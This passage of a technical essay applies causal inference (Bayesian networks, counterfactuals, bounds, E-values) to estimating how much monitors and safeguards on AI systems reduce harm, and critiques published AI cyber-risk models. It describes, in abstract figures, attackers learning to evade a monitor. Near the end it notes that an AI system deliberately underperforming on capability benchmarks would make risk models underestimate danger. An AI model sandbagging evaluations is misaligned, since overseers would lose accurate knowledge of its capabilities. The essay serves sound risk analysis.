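0.01 × (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.50) = 0.275%

and the reduction falls to 45%. The monitor's software has not changed, but its probability table has, because the table describes how the monitor performs against the attacks it actually faces.

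Detection and the attackers' methods influence each other, and an ordinary Bayesian network cannot contain such a loop. A dynamic Bayesian network avoids the loop by giving each quantity a separate node for each period. January's methods affect January's detection, which affects February's methods, and so on, so all the arrows point forward in time.

Suppose detection starts at 90% and falls by ten percentage points a month until it reaches 50% in the fifth month, where it stays. The monthly rate of harm rises from 0.095% to 0.275% and averages 0.2375% over the year. The monitor reduces harm by 81% in its first month, 52.5% over its first year and 45% in the long run. An analyst who wanted only the long-run figure could enter 50% in a network without time steps, but would need time steps to calculate the effect of updating the monitor in July. If the update restores detection to 90% and attackers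 catch up at the same pace, the monthly rate averages 0.2% over the year, 60% lower than it would be without the monitor.

Even with time steps in the network, an analyst has to estimate how fast attackers learn, and data from before the monitor existed contain little information about that. Testing the monitor against attackers who are allowed to keep trying would help more than testing it on a fixed set of old attacks.

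### Forecasts that change what they forecast

People may also react to the risk estimate itself. Suppose an operator without a monitor will install one only if the forecast rate of harm is above 0.3%. Every forecast will then be wrong, because a forecast above 0.3% leads the operator to install the monitor, which lowers the rate to 0.095%, while a forecast of 0.3% or less leaves the operator without a monitor and the rate at 0.5%.

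Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij analyse problems of this kind in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025). They count a forecast as correct if it still matches the world after people have reacted to it, which makes it a fixed point. Their example of a forecast with no fixed point is a warning of rising Covid-19 cases that leads governments to impose social distancing, which prevents the rise. They recommend forecasting the outcome separately for each possible response. In the monitor example, the analyst would forecast a rate of 0.5% without the monitor and 0.095% with it, and both forecasts hold whatever the operator decides.

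This works only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the response it conditions on. Boeken and colleagues prove that, if an analyst knows only the causal graph, this condition is also necessary to guarantee that a correct forecast exists. A published risk estimate could easily violate it. If attackers read that the monitor misses one attack in ten and set out to discover which ones, the forecast changes the rate of harm even with the monitor installed. The analyst would then have to condition on the attackers' response too, or keep the details from them.

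### Forecasts and past incidents

A forecast about the monitor concerns sessions that haven't happened yet. After an accident, people ask whether a safeguard would have prevented that accident. This is a counterfactual question, so the answer has to account for what happened, including the harm. Ruiz-Tagle and colleagues argue that several earlier risk studies described as counterfactual were about interventions, because they left this evidence out. One of these studies simulated different levels of disruption from the 2015 cyberattack on Ukraine's electricity network.

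Ruiz-Tagle and colleagues use a twin network, Pearl's method for representing the actual world alongside a possible world where something was different. Their case study is a gas explosion in Sun Prairie, Wisconsin. On 10 July 2018, a VC Tech crew drilling to install fibre-optic lines struck a gas main. Gas spread underground into nearby buildings and exploded about an hour later, killing one person, injuring eight and causing roughly $20 million in damage.

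State law required VC Tech to notify a hotline before digging, so that a locating firm could mark the buried pipes. VC Tech didn't do this and instead relied on marks made in June for a different drilling company, which had since lost the job. The federal pipeline regulator named the missing notification as the root cause. VC Tech said the marks were wrong, which nobody could confirm or refute. The locating firm answered that careful digging could have prevented the accident even if the marks were wrong.

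To study these claims, Ruiz-Tagle and colleagues took a network of excavation risk, simplified it from 64 nodes to 23, and entered the known circumstances, such as a professional crew digging under pavement without having given notice. With only this information, the network gives a 25.75% chance of hitting a pipe. They then built a twin network for each question in the following way:

1. Copy the node that might have been different, the outcome, and everything downstream of either. The copies form the possible world. All other nodes, such as the terrain, belong to both worlds.
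2. Enter what is known about the actual world, including that the crew hit the pipe. Bayes' rule updates the shared nodes, so the possible world starts from the circumstances that probably prevailed that day.
3. In the possible world, delete the arrows into the node that is to be different and set its state. Then read off the probability of the copied outcome.

| What is set in the possible world | Probability of a pipe hit |
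|---|---|
| VC Tech gives notice | 10.39% |
| The marks are wrong | 68.03% |
| The marks are wrong, but VC Tech gives notice | 11.85% |
| The marks are wrong, but the crew digs test holes and keeps its distance from the pipe | 60.75% |

According to these results, notice would have made a hit unlikely even if the marks were wrong. Careful digging, the remedy the locating firm had in mind, would have lowered the probability only from 68.03% to 60.75%. Ruiz-Tagle and colleagues conclude that the industry needs further safeguards, because failure to give notice is common and the recommended digging practices do little to make up for wrong marks.

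They compare the 10.39% with the original 25.75%, but the 25.75% is a forecast made without knowing that the crew hit the pipe, which the 10.39% takes into account. Comparing rows within the table is safer because they all use the same evidence, and Ruiz-Tagle and colleagues advise readers to compare scenarios rather than rely on individual values. VC Tech's complaint calls for a different calculation because the company claimed that the marks actually were wrong. The natural question is how probable wrong marks are, given that the crew hit a pipe, and ordinary conditioning answers it without a possible world.

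Ruiz-Tagle and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can rerun the accident to check these answers. The answers are therefore only as good as the network. The possible world may also need nodes that the original network lacks. For instance, to ask what would have happened if the main had carried a blend of hydrogen and natural gas, an analyst would have to add the effect of hydrogen on steel pipes.

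### Would an alarm have stopped this attack?

Suppose an attack on the AI system caused harm and the monitor stayed silent. The forecast probability of harm under a forced alarm, 0.05%, doesn't help in judging this case, because it averages over all sessions, 99% of which are not attacks. In a twin network, we infer from the harm that this session was an attack, and we carry that fact over to the possible world where the alarm is set on. The probability of harm there is 5%, so the twin network gives a 95% chance that an alarm would have prevented the harm.

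This figure depends on the hidden assumption that the attack is a fresh one with an ordinary chance of success. The copied harm node uses the same probability table as the original, but nothing links the chance factors in the two worlds. This attack is known to have succeeded without an alarm, and whatever made it succeed might also have helped it succeed despite one. Ruiz-Tagle and colleagues mention that twin networks were developed mainly for functional models, in which a node's state follows exactly from its parents and a background variable that represents everything else. Both worlds share that variable, which a probability table does not include.

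Suppose there are 1,000 attacks, and the ones the monitor misses are no more or less dangerous than the rest. If no alarm went off in any of them, 500 would cause harm. If an alarm went off in all of them, 50 would. The tables do not determine how these two groups overlap. If all 50 are among the 500, alarms would have prevented 450 of the 500 harmful attacks, or 90%. If none are, because those 50 attacks cause harm only when an alarm goes off, alarms would have prevented all 500. For a harmful attack that raised no alarm, the probability that an alarm would have prevented the harm is therefore between 90% and 100%, and more data on how often alarms and harm occur together cannot narrow this range.

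If we assume that an alarm never causes harm that silence would have avoided (monotonicity), all 50 attacks must be among the 500, and the answer is exactly 90%. The assumption is plausible if staff respond to an alarm by blocking the session. It is less plausible if an alarm can tip off an attacker, who then does as much damage as possible before losing access.

A company that had no monitor when the harm occurred would ask whether having one would have prevented it. The monitor might have missed the attack, so under monotonicity the probability that it would have prevented the harm is 90% × 90%, or 81%. Without monotonicity, the probability is between 81% and 90%.

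## How can the effect be estimated without an experiment?

Suppose nobody recorded the organisations' exposure in the exposure example. The analyst knows only how many organisations did and did not run the safeguard, and how many in each group suffered serious misuse. The adjustment formula needs misuse rates at each level of exposure, so the analyst cannot use it.

The records still put limits on the answer. Setting the safeguard on everywhere would change nothing for the 34% of organisations that already run it, and those that run it and suffer misuse make up 0.98% of all organisations. Nobody has seen the other 66% with the safeguard on. At one extreme none of them would suffer misuse, and at the other they all would:

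P(H and S = on) ≤ P(H | do(S = on)) ≤ P(H and S = on) + P(S = off)

P(H | do(S = on)) therefore lies between 0.98% and 66.98%. By the same reasoning, P(H | do(S = off)) lies between 0.84% and 34.84%. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) proves that such bounds are the tightest possible without further assumptions. The safeguard could reduce misuse by up to 33.9 percentage points or increase it by up to 66.1. For a safeguard that is either on or off, the interval for the effect is always 100 points wide and always includes zero, so the data alone can never show whether the safeguard helps. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), Cochran used bounds of this kind in 1953 for surveys with missing answers but abandoned them because they were often too wide. Manski applied them to causal effects in 1990.

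The lower limit is informative, however. If a mandate left existing users' rates unchanged, it could not bring misuse below 0.98%. Today's rate is 1.82%, so a mandate could cut misuse by at most about 46%, whatever the organisations' exposure.

Assumptions narrow the bounds, and *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends reporting how much each one contributes:

| Assumption | Misuse if set on | Misuse if set off |
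|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98% to 66.98% | 0.84% to 34.84% |
| Misuse is between 0.5% and 10% in every kind of organisation | 1.31% to 7.58% | 1.01% to 4.24% |
| Users are at least as much at risk as non-users would be in the same state | 0.98% to 2.88% | 1.27% to 34.84% |
| The safeguard never causes misuse | 0.98% to 1.82% | 1.82% to 34.84% |

The true values, 1.4% and 2.8%, lie inside every range. The limits of 0.5% and 10% follow *Simple yet Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding* (2021), in which the analyst states the lowest and highest probability of harm in any group. An analyst who knows that threatened organisations are keener to adopt the safeguard could defend the assumption about users, which *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) calls monotone treatment selection. Under this assumption, the safeguard could raise the probability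 of harm by a factor of at most 2.26, the observed ratio.

Only the last assumption determines the direction of the effect, because it rules out the opposite direction in advance. Tian and Pearl show how an experiment could refute it. If organisations forced to run the safeguard had a misuse rate above 1.82%, the safeguard would have to cause misuse in some of them. In the version of the example where a strict safeguard attracts attackers, the misuse rate under forced use is 2.88%, so such a trial would refute the assumption.

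### Measuring the confounder

The most direct remedy is to measure exposure and adjust for it. *Causal Machine Learning for Risk Informed Decision Making in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (D'Souza and Cheng, 2026) demonstrates this on simulated records of a system with a pump. The system failed in 42.0% of cases where the pump had failed and 5.1% of the others, a gap of 37 points. Part of this gap arose because harsh operating conditions made both failures far more common. After adjustment, the probability of system failure was 21.2% with the pump forced to fail and 6.4% with it forced to work, a gap of 15 points, so more than half of the observed gap came from confounding. Adjustment was easy in this example because the researchers generated the data and knew what to adjust for. The example is also not entirely consistent, because the system always fails when the pump does in the fault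 tree, but not in the simulated records.

Real analysts often have only a proxy, an imperfect indicator of the confounder. Suppose that organisations in the exposure example fill in a questionnaire that classifies their exposure correctly 80% or 95% of the time, with errors that are unrelated to the safeguard or to misuse. Adjusting for the questionnaire result gives these estimates:

| Measure of exposure | Estimated misuse, set on | Estimated misuse, set off | Ratio |
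|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.88% | 1.27% | 2.26 |
| 80% accurate | 2.35% | 1.37% | 1.72 |
| 95% accurate | 1.68% | 1.78% | 0.94 |
| Exact | 1.40% | 2.80% | 0.50 |

With the 80% questionnaire, the safeguard still appears to increase misuse. With the 95% questionnaire, it appears to reduce misuse by only 6%, although it actually halves misuse. A small error rate biases the estimate this much because very few highly exposed organisations go without the safeguard. Among organisations without the safeguard that the 95% questionnaire classes as highly exposed, 63% actually have low exposure, so the comparison group looks much safer than it should. A statement that the analysis adjusted for threat level is therefore weak assurance unless the analyst also reports how accurately threat level was measured.

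### A step between the safeguard and the harm

An analyst who cannot measure the confounder may be able to measure how the safeguard works. Suppose the safeguard is automatic updating, which prevents misuse only by keeping software up to date. Exposure again influences who switches the safeguard on and how much misuse occurs, and nobody has recorded it. The records show:

| Automatic updating | Share with software up to date | Misuse, up to date | Misuse, out of date |
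|---|---|---|---|
| On | 90% | 2.31% | 5.76% |
| Off | 30% | 0.51% | 1.27% |

Overall, misuse is 2.65% with updating on and 1.04% with it off, so updating looks harmful. The front-door formula, which Pearl derives from his rules for actions, gives a different answer:

P(h | do(S = s)) = sum over m of P(m | s) × [sum over s′ of P(h | s′, m) × P(s′)]

Here m is whether the software is up to date, and s′ runs over both states of the safeguard. The bracket gives the effect of up-to-date software on misuse. The back-door path from software to misuse runs through the safeguard and then exposure, so averaging over the safeguard's states blocks it. With 34% of organisations using the safeguard, the bracket comes to 0.34 × 2.31% + 0.66 × 0.51%, or 1.12%, for up-to-date software, and 2.80% for out-of-date software. The analyst then weights these by how often each safeguard setting leads to up-to-date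 software:

P(H | do(S = on)) = 0.9 × 1.12% + 0.1 × 2.80% = 1.29%

P(H | do(S = off)) = 0.3 × 1.12% + 0.7 × 2.80% = 2.30%

Automatic updating cuts misuse by 44%, and the analyst has found this out without knowing anyone's exposure.

Pearl illustrates this with smoking. A hidden gene might cause both a craving for nicotine and lung cancer, as the tobacco industry claimed, but measurements of tar in the lungs would still reveal the effect of smoking. This works only if smoking causes cancer solely through tar and the gene affects tar only through smoking. The updating example needs the same two conditions. It fails if threatened operators without automatic updates install patches by hand, because exposure then affects the software directly. That seems quite likely, and many safeguards will have the same problem, since people under threat tend to take several precautions at once.

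### Staggered roll-outs

An instrument is something that changes who has a safeguard but has no other connection with harm. A vendor that introduces a safeguard in alphabetical order provides one. Suppose it offers the safeguard to half of its customers this year and the rest next year, and nobody can get it early. Customers who receive the offer adopt as in the exposure example, so 34% take it up. Misuse this year is 1.82% among all customers with the offer and 2.80% among those still waiting. The adopters alone account for the difference, so dividing by their share gives the effect on them:

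(1.82% − 2.80%) / 0.34 = −2.88 percentage points

Adopters' observed rate is 2.88%, which means it would have been 5.76% without the safeguard, so the safeguard halves their risk. Again, the analyst did not need to measure exposure. Comparing adopters with customers who declined the offer would have reintroduced the confounding.

In economics, compliers are people who take up a treatment because of the instrument. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) explains that the data identify the average effect for compliers but leave the effect on other groups uncertain. In this roll-out, nobody knows how the customers who declined would have fared with the safeguard on. If the analyst assumes that the safeguard never causes misuse, the rate with it on everywhere lies between 0.98% and 1.82%. The waiting customers show that the rate with it off everywhere is 2.80%, so the safeguard cuts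 risk by between 35% and 65%. Without that assumption, the range of possible effects still includes zero. *Instrumental Variables* (2014) recommends reporting both the complier effect and the bounds, because two data sets can give the same bounds when only one contains clear evidence of an effect on anybody.

A roll-out can fail as an instrument if the vendor starts with the customers who complain most about attacks, or if the offer itself makes customers more watchful. It can also fail if attackers blocked by the early customers turn to those still waiting, which raises misuse in the comparison group and exaggerates the benefit. The standard methods exclude this last problem by assuming that each customer's outcome depends only on its own safeguard. The data can sometimes show that an instrument is invalid. If each wave of a roll-out gives its own bounds on the misuse rate with the safeguard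 set on, the instrument is invalid when those bounds do not overlap.

### Before and after

When the installation date of a safeguard is known, an analyst can compare each organisation before and after that date. This removes confounders that stay constant, such as the organisation's line of business. But organisations tend to install safeguards after something has gone wrong, which can bias the comparison.

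Suppose that each of 1,000 operators averages two incidents a year, and that only chance makes one year worse than another. About 143 will have four or more incidents this year, with an average of 4.5. Half of these 143 install a monitor that does nothing. Next year they average two incidents again, so the monitor appears to have reduced incidents by 56%. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

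A control group solves the problem only if it had an equally bad year. The operators who also had four or more incidents but installed nothing fall back to two as well, which shows that the monitor made no difference. The 857 operators with fewer incidents would be a poor control group because they averaged 1.6 this year and will rise to two next year. Compared with them, the useless monitor would appear to cut incidents by 65%. In general, the comparison assumes that both groups would have changed in the same proportion without the safeguard.

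Road safety researchers have faced this problem when evaluating speed cameras. British authorities often put cameras where casualties had just been unusually high, while casualties were also falling nationally. Allsop (2010), in *The Effectiveness of Speed Cameras*, reviewed the evidence from more than 4,000 sites and concluded that the cameras had not caused all of the decrease there. After allowing for the trend and regression to the mean, he estimated that cameras had prevented about 3,600 injury collisions in the year to March 2004 and saved about 1,000 people from death or serious injury. At some British sites, the trend and regression to the mean seem to account for the entire fall in casualties.

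Allsop considers the correction for regression to the mean important but hard to estimate, and puts the number of people saved from death or serious injury between 800 and 1,300. Two other findings support his conclusion that cameras work. The adjusted figures roughly match what researchers would expect from the fall in average speeds, given how speed affects collisions elsewhere. Speeds also rose again at various sites where drivers could see that the cameras were out of action. A worsening after a safeguard is removed is useful evidence because neither a downward trend nor regression to the mean would produce it.

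Newcastle University's *Road Safety Enforcement review* (2025) estimates that mobile cameras in North Yorkshire and York have reduced casualties by 36%, after removing both effects. It compares the five years before each deployment with the five years after, using an empirical Bayes method. This method estimates a site's underlying casualty rate by combining its own record with the record expected of similar sites, so a single bad year has less influence on the estimate. An operator should make the same correction before attributing a drop in incidents to a new AI monitor.

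### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

When none of these methods is available, an analyst can still ask how strong a confounder would have to be to explain the observed difference. Epidemiologists began doing this during the dispute over smoking, when Cornfield and colleagues responded to suggestions like Fisher's that a hidden factor explained the link with lung cancer. They showed that if smokers had k times the lung cancer rate of nonsmokers, a hidden factor could account for the difference only if it was at least k times as common among smokers.

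Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, derived a more general result that uses two ratios. In the careful-developer example, non-adopters have 3.16 times the harm rate of adopters (3.70% against 1.17%). Let a be how many times more common the risky trait is among non-adopters, and b how many times the trait multiplies harm. The bounding factor is

B = (a × b) / (a + b − 1)

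and the true ratio is at least the observed ratio divided by B. Developers who are not careful make up 90% of non-adopters and 10% of adopters, so a is 9. They cause four times as much harm, so b is 4. B is then 36 / 12 = 3.0, and the true ratio is at least 3.16 / 3.0, or 1.05. The actual value is 1.11. Even an analyst who had never identified individual careful developers, but could estimate those two ratios, would know that the safeguard reduces harm by at least 5%.

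The E-value condenses this into one number. It is the smallest value that a and b could both take and still explain away the whole difference:

E-value = R + √(R × (R − 1))

Here R is the observed ratio, which the analyst first inverts if it is below 1, as *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* explains. For the careful developers, R is 3.16 and the E-value is 5.8. At least one of a and b must be that large for confounding alone to produce the difference. Carefulness meets this condition because a is 9, but b would then have to be at least 4.33 and is only 4, so carefulness alone cannot quite account for the difference.

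An E-value of 5.8 sounds reassuring, but in this example confounding makes a 10% reduction look like one of 68%. The E-value concerns whether there is any effect, which is seldom enough for a risk estimate. Ding and VanderWeele also give a formula for reducing the observed ratio to some other value R*:

threshold = (R + √(R × (R − R*))) / R*

For a claim that the safeguard at least halves harm, R* is 2 and the threshold is 2.5. With a confounder whose ratios are both 2.5, the true effect could be only a halving, and with a stronger confounder it could be smaller. An analyst who wants to defend a stated reduction should report the threshold for that reduction as well as the E-value.

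In the exposure example, the confounder is strong enough to reverse the result. High exposure is 17.5 times as common among users of the safeguard and makes misuse 10 times as likely, so B is 6.6. With an observed ratio of 2.26, the true ratio could therefore be as low as 0.34, and it is actually 0.5.

Ding and VanderWeele acknowledge that "without assumptions" in their title needs qualifying. The inequality holds for any confounder or combination of confounders, but choosing values for a and b is itself an assumption. VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, decline to give a cut-off for a large E-value, because what counts as large depends on the subject and on what the study has already adjusted for. They say that even a large E-value provides little evidence of an effect when several important confounders are unmeasured. This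 is a serious limitation for AI safeguards, because careful developers differ from others in several ways at once.

They ask researchers to name the likely confounders, compare the E-value with the strength of the confounders they did measure, and calculate a second E-value from the confidence limit closest to no effect. They also discuss a survey by Blum and colleagues in which only 34 of 87 articles that used E-values named specific unmeasured confounders. Of 69 comparison articles from the same journals, 52 did not discuss unmeasured confounding.

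### What incident databases leave out

All these methods need records of organisations that suffered no harm, which an incident database does not contain. In the exposure example, the safeguard is on in 54% of misuse cases (0.98 / 1.82). That figure alone is not enough to tell whether the safeguard helps. Only 34% of deployments use it, so misuse is 2.26 times as common with the safeguard as without it. If 80% of deployments used it, the same 54% would mean that misuse was 71% less common with it.

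To turn incident counts into rates, the analyst needs the numbers of deployments with and without the safeguard. These numbers give only the confounded rates of 2.88% and 1.27%. To find that the safeguard halves the risk, the analyst also needs to know how many deployments of each kind faced high exposure, including those that had no incident. A register of deployments would therefore have to record threat levels as well as safeguards.

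*Bayesian network analysis of accident risk in information-deficient scenarios* raises a similar problem in workplace safety, where researchers typically design and train their networks on accident reports alone. The paper adds situations without accidents and claims that this reveals the causal relationship between work setting and risk. The extra cases supply the denominators for accident rates, but they don't remove confounding, so the causal claim still needs assumptions about the arrows, as it would in any network.

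Safeguards can also change which incidents people record. Suppose the safeguard in the exposure example includes logging, so that operators notice 90% of misuse when the safeguard is on and 30% when it is off. The safeguard would then be on in 78% of recorded cases, even though it halves misuse. A developer could easily end up with the worst published record because it monitors its systems well.

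Seat belts pose a related problem. American researchers had data only on fatal crashes, so a crash may be missing from the data because a belt saved the person wearing it. Suppose that 1,000 belted and 1,000 unbelted drivers have serious two-car crashes, that 5% of the belted drivers and 10% of the unbelted drivers die, and that someone in the other car dies in a tenth of the crashes, whether or not the driver dies. The data will contain 145 crashes of belted drivers, 50 of whom died, and 190 crashes of unbelted drivers, 100 of whom died. The death rates in the data are 34% and 53%, so belts appear to cut deaths by about a third when they really halve them.

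Levitt and Porter (2001), in *Sample Selection In The Estimation Of Air Bag And Seat Belt Effectiveness*, proposed using only crashes in which someone in a different vehicle died. Those crashes enter the data whether or not the driver survives. In the invented example, there are 100 such crashes for each group, with 5 deaths among belted drivers and 10 among unbelted ones, which gives the correct answer. Levitt and Porter found that seat belts were more effective than earlier studies had suggested and air bags less effective, so the correction does not always favour the safeguard. A similar method might work for attacks on AI systems. An analyst could take attack campaigns that were discovered because they harmed one organisation, and compare outcomes for the campaigns' other targets with and without the safeguard. The analyst would need a list of those targets, including the ones that were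 not harmed.

### Adjusting for a consequence

Adjusting for everything on record gives a wrong estimate when the record includes consequences of the safeguard. In the updating example, if software is made up to date, the misuse rate is 1.12% whether automatic updating is on or off. Even if a lottery had decided who got automatic updating, an analyst who compared only organisations with up-to-date software would conclude that automatic updating has no effect. The front-door formula avoids this error because it also counts how much the safeguard changes the share of organisations with up-to-date software.

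Adjusting for a consequence can also reverse an effect. In the earlier example of a filter backed up by a monitor, turning the filter on cuts successful attacks by 59%. Suppose an engineer switches the filter on and off at random, which rules out confounding, but then compares only the attacks that reached the system, thinking this makes the comparison fairer. Of those attacks, 30% succeed with the filter on and 4.9% with it off. The filter appears to make attacks six times as likely to succeed because it stops nearly all the unskilled attackers but only half of the skilled ones.

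D'Souza and Cheng report the effect of pump failure after adjusting for both harsh conditions and operator success. In their fault tree, operator failure has its own causes, so adjusting for operator success should not distort their result. In a real plant, though, a broken pump could make the operators' task harder. The adjusted estimate would then leave out part of the damage that pump failure causes.

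Analysts can avoid most of these errors by adjusting only for conditions recorded before the safeguard was turned on. If a safeguard starts in January, the analyst should use the threat rating from the previous December, because a rating from the following December may reflect attackers whom the safeguard attracted or deterred during the year.

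## Do current AI risk networks support claims about safeguards?

AI companies mostly manage severe risks with if-then rules, under which they add certain safeguards if a system shows a certain dangerous capability. These rules don't require an estimate of the probability of harm, so they leave open how much the safeguards reduce that probability. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason to build quantitative risk models.

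Regulators have begun to ask for risk modelling without specifying how to do it. Jackson and colleagues describe the main requirements in a 2026 report on a workshop with 22 experts. The code of practice under the EU's AI Act calls on signatories to estimate and model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, but it does not define these methods, and the field has not agreed on what they are. California's SB 53 requires developers to assess risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and to publish their mitigation protocols. As Jackson and colleagues describe them, these rules would not stop a developer from reporting a conditional probability as a safeguard's effect.

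### Models of AI-enabled cyberattacks

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a method with six steps. Analysts choose attack scenarios, break each one into parts, estimate the risk without AI, choose indicators of AI capability, ask experts how each part would change at different levels of capability, and combine the answers. The expected yearly damage is the product of four quantities:

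damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

Suppose that 100 criminal groups each make five attempts a year, that 2% of attempts succeed and that each success costs $1 million. The expected damage is $10 million. If AI lets each group make eight attempts and doubles the chance of success, the expected damage rises to $32 million. (These numbers are invented.)

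The probability of success comes from a Bayesian network of attack steps, such as getting into a system, moving through it and stealing data. The steps are from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Each step is a node that succeeds or fails. An attack needs every step to succeed, although attackers can complete some steps in more than one way. The main text says that the arcs show "precedence or direct influence", while the glossary says they represent conditional dependencies. An analyst can forecast with either reading, but graph surgery needs arcs that represent influence.

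In their cyber report, Murray and colleagues apply the method to nine scenarios, from simple phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. They took the baseline numbers from incident records, government agencies and security firms, and a specialist reviewed each model. For one scenario, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how AI would change the numbers. To produce more estimates, the researchers prompted language models to play experts. These simulated experts gave probabilities close to the human ones but often predicted smaller increases in quantities such as the number of attackers. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems available in 2025 raised the expected damage. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact figures for now.

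Murray and colleagues also tested whether a reviewer would notice bad numbers. They falsified three of the twelve probabilities in one model before sending it to an expert, who objected to all three. This is reassuring about the review of individual estimates, but it is little evidence that a reviewer would notice a missing common cause, because every individual number would still look reasonable.

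### Harm with and without AI

A comparison of harm with and without AI assistance describes an intervention. In the cyber report, the added risk is the difference between a world where all attackers in the scenario make full use of AI and one where AI gives them no useful help. To calculate it, analysts replace the baseline values with values for attackers who have AI and recompute the total, which amounts to a mechanism intervention on several nodes at once. They do not compare attackers who happen to use AI with those who do not, a comparison that the attackers' skill would probably confound.

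The elicitation mostly fits this purpose. In one sample question, experts estimate how likely a criminal group "with full access to this LLM" (a large language model) would be to develop a certain kind of malware. Because the question stipulates that the group has access, experts have no reason to infer anything about the group from its access.

However, the two halves of the comparison come from different periods. Most baseline data are two or three years old, from before attackers widely used AI. Murray and colleagues support this choice by noting that even in May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved only 12.5% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. Experts estimating the effect of AI may instead picture today's defences and criminal markets, which would then account for part of the difference. The researchers give the experts base rates and past cases, which should help, but could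 also ask them to assume that defences stay at the baseline level.

A subtler problem concerns the benchmark scores that indicate capability. The researchers encourage experts to infer what else an AI system could probably do if it could solve a given task. This is conditioning, and it is the right operation when a developer has tested a new system and wants to know how dangerous it is. But changing a benchmark score, like changing the barometer reading, need not change what it indicates. If a developer trained a system to fail tasks that resemble the benchmark, the mapping would give a lower risk estimate even if attackers could still use the underlying abilities. Murray and colleagues similarly warn that if an AI system deliberately underperforms, or if testers do not try hard enough to bring out its abilities, every risk model that uses the scores will underestimate risk at the same time.

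They also propose checking the models against real damage. They would treat it as significant evidence against a model if it predicted a tenfold increase in harm and yearly estimates showed no effect. This evidence seems weaker than they suggest, because companies may have prevented the increase by strengthening their defences in response to AI. The researchers acknowledge elsewhere that attribution is difficult when AI capabilities and attack statistics are both changing. Their other proposal avoids this problem by registering predictions before experiments that compare people with and without AI assistance.

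### Where the safeguards are

The nine cyber models assume that attackers have full access to an AI system's dangerous capabilities, either because they bypass its safeguards or because they modify a system whose parameters anyone can download. The models therefore leave out the effect of a developer's safeguards, but they can still give a rough upper limit on how much those safeguards would help. In the invented example, safeguards that denied every attacker useful AI would reduce damage from $32 million to $10 million at best, a cut of 69%.

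Safeguards that work on only half of the groups would not necessarily achieve half of that, because the groups that get around them are probably more skilled and may cause most of the damage. Groups that lose access to one AI system may also switch to another. To estimate the effect, an analyst would need to add a node for whether a group has access. This node would need arrows from the safeguard and from the group's skill, and skill would also need an arrow to each attack step.

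The models include the target companies' defences only indirectly, because experts take a system's filters and passwords into account when they estimate how often attackers get in. Murray and colleagues say that the models can help defenders set priorities by revealing bottlenecks, the steps where attacks are most likely to fail. However, a bottleneck is not necessarily the best place for a new safeguard. Suppose an attack has three steps with success rates of 40%, 50% and 10%, so 2% of attempts succeed. Halving any of the three rates would halve the overall rate. Taking five percentage points off the third rate would lower the overall rate to 1%, while taking them off the second would lower it only to 1.8%. The best place therefore depends on how much each safeguard would lower the rate at its step, which the analyst has to find out separately.

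In these models, each step's success rate is conditional on success at the previous steps. Multiplying the rates gives a correct forecast even if skilled attackers tend to succeed at every step. But changing one rate to estimate the effect of an intervention may give a wrong answer, because the intervention also changes which attackers reach the next step.

In the earlier example of a filter backed up by a monitor, the filter misses 6.8% of attempts and the monitor misses 30% of those. An analyst who wants to know what the filter contributes might raise the filter's miss rate to 100% and leave the monitor's at 30%. The model would then show the filter reducing successful attempts by 93% instead of the real 59%, because the 30% applies only to attackers who have already got past the filter.

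The error is probably smaller in the cyber models because each scenario fixes the type of attacker, which removes much of the variation in skill. The method also lets analysts add skill as a common parent of several steps. Analysts may underestimate safeguards, however, because the models omit the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers. The researchers expect more people to try when attacks are more likely to succeed. If so, a safeguard that makes attacks harder would also deter some attackers, and the models would leave out this benefit.

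### Entering evidence on an email filter

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes estimating the probability that AI has pushed a cyber risk past an intolerable level, using a network that includes safeguards as nodes. In its phishing example, whether an employee opens a malicious email depends on attackers' capabilities, such as an AI system's command of language, and on defences, such as email filtering.

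The networks' probabilities would come from benchmarks, red-team exercises, threat reports and experts. An expert's opinion would count as a number of hypothetical observations, more if the expert is confident, and real data would then update it. Jackson and colleagues have built only small illustrative networks so far, and they say that no standard method exists for turning evaluation results into probabilities. They describe the arcs as "probabilistic interactions and influences" in one passage and as causal relationships in another.

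The choice between conditioning and intervening matters because these networks are meant to answer questions such as which defence reduces risk most. They are meant to support three kinds of analysis. The first traces an outcome back to its likely causes, which correctly uses conditioning. The second varies the probabilities of root nodes, which gives the effect of an intervention if the arcs are causal. The third lets users enter hypothetical states for any node to explore "what-if" scenarios, which is safe for root nodes but can give the wrong answer for a node with parents.

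There is good reason to give the email-filtering node a parent. In their review of the evidence, Jackson and colleagues say that AI-enhanced attacks weaken traditional countermeasures, which suggests an arrow from the AI system's command of language to how well the filter works. That same command of language makes employees more likely to open the emails that get through, so it is a confounder. To see its effect, suppose that half of phishing campaigns use AI that writes highly convincing emails, and that the other numbers, also invented, are:

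| Emails | Probability that the filter works well | Employee opens one, filter works well | Employee opens one, filter works badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly convincing | 0.3 | 10% | 30% |
| Ordinary | 0.8 | 2% | 6% |

A filter that works well cuts the risk by two thirds for either kind of email. Entering "works well" as evidence lowers the probability of highly convincing emails from 50% to 27% and gives a 4.2% probability that an employee opens an email. Entering "works badly" gives 78% and 24.7%, so the filter appears to cut the risk by 83%. Surgery deletes the arrow into the filter node, which keeps the mix of emails at half and half. The probability that an employee opens an email is then 6% if the filter works well and 18% if it works badly, which is the correct reduction of two thirds.

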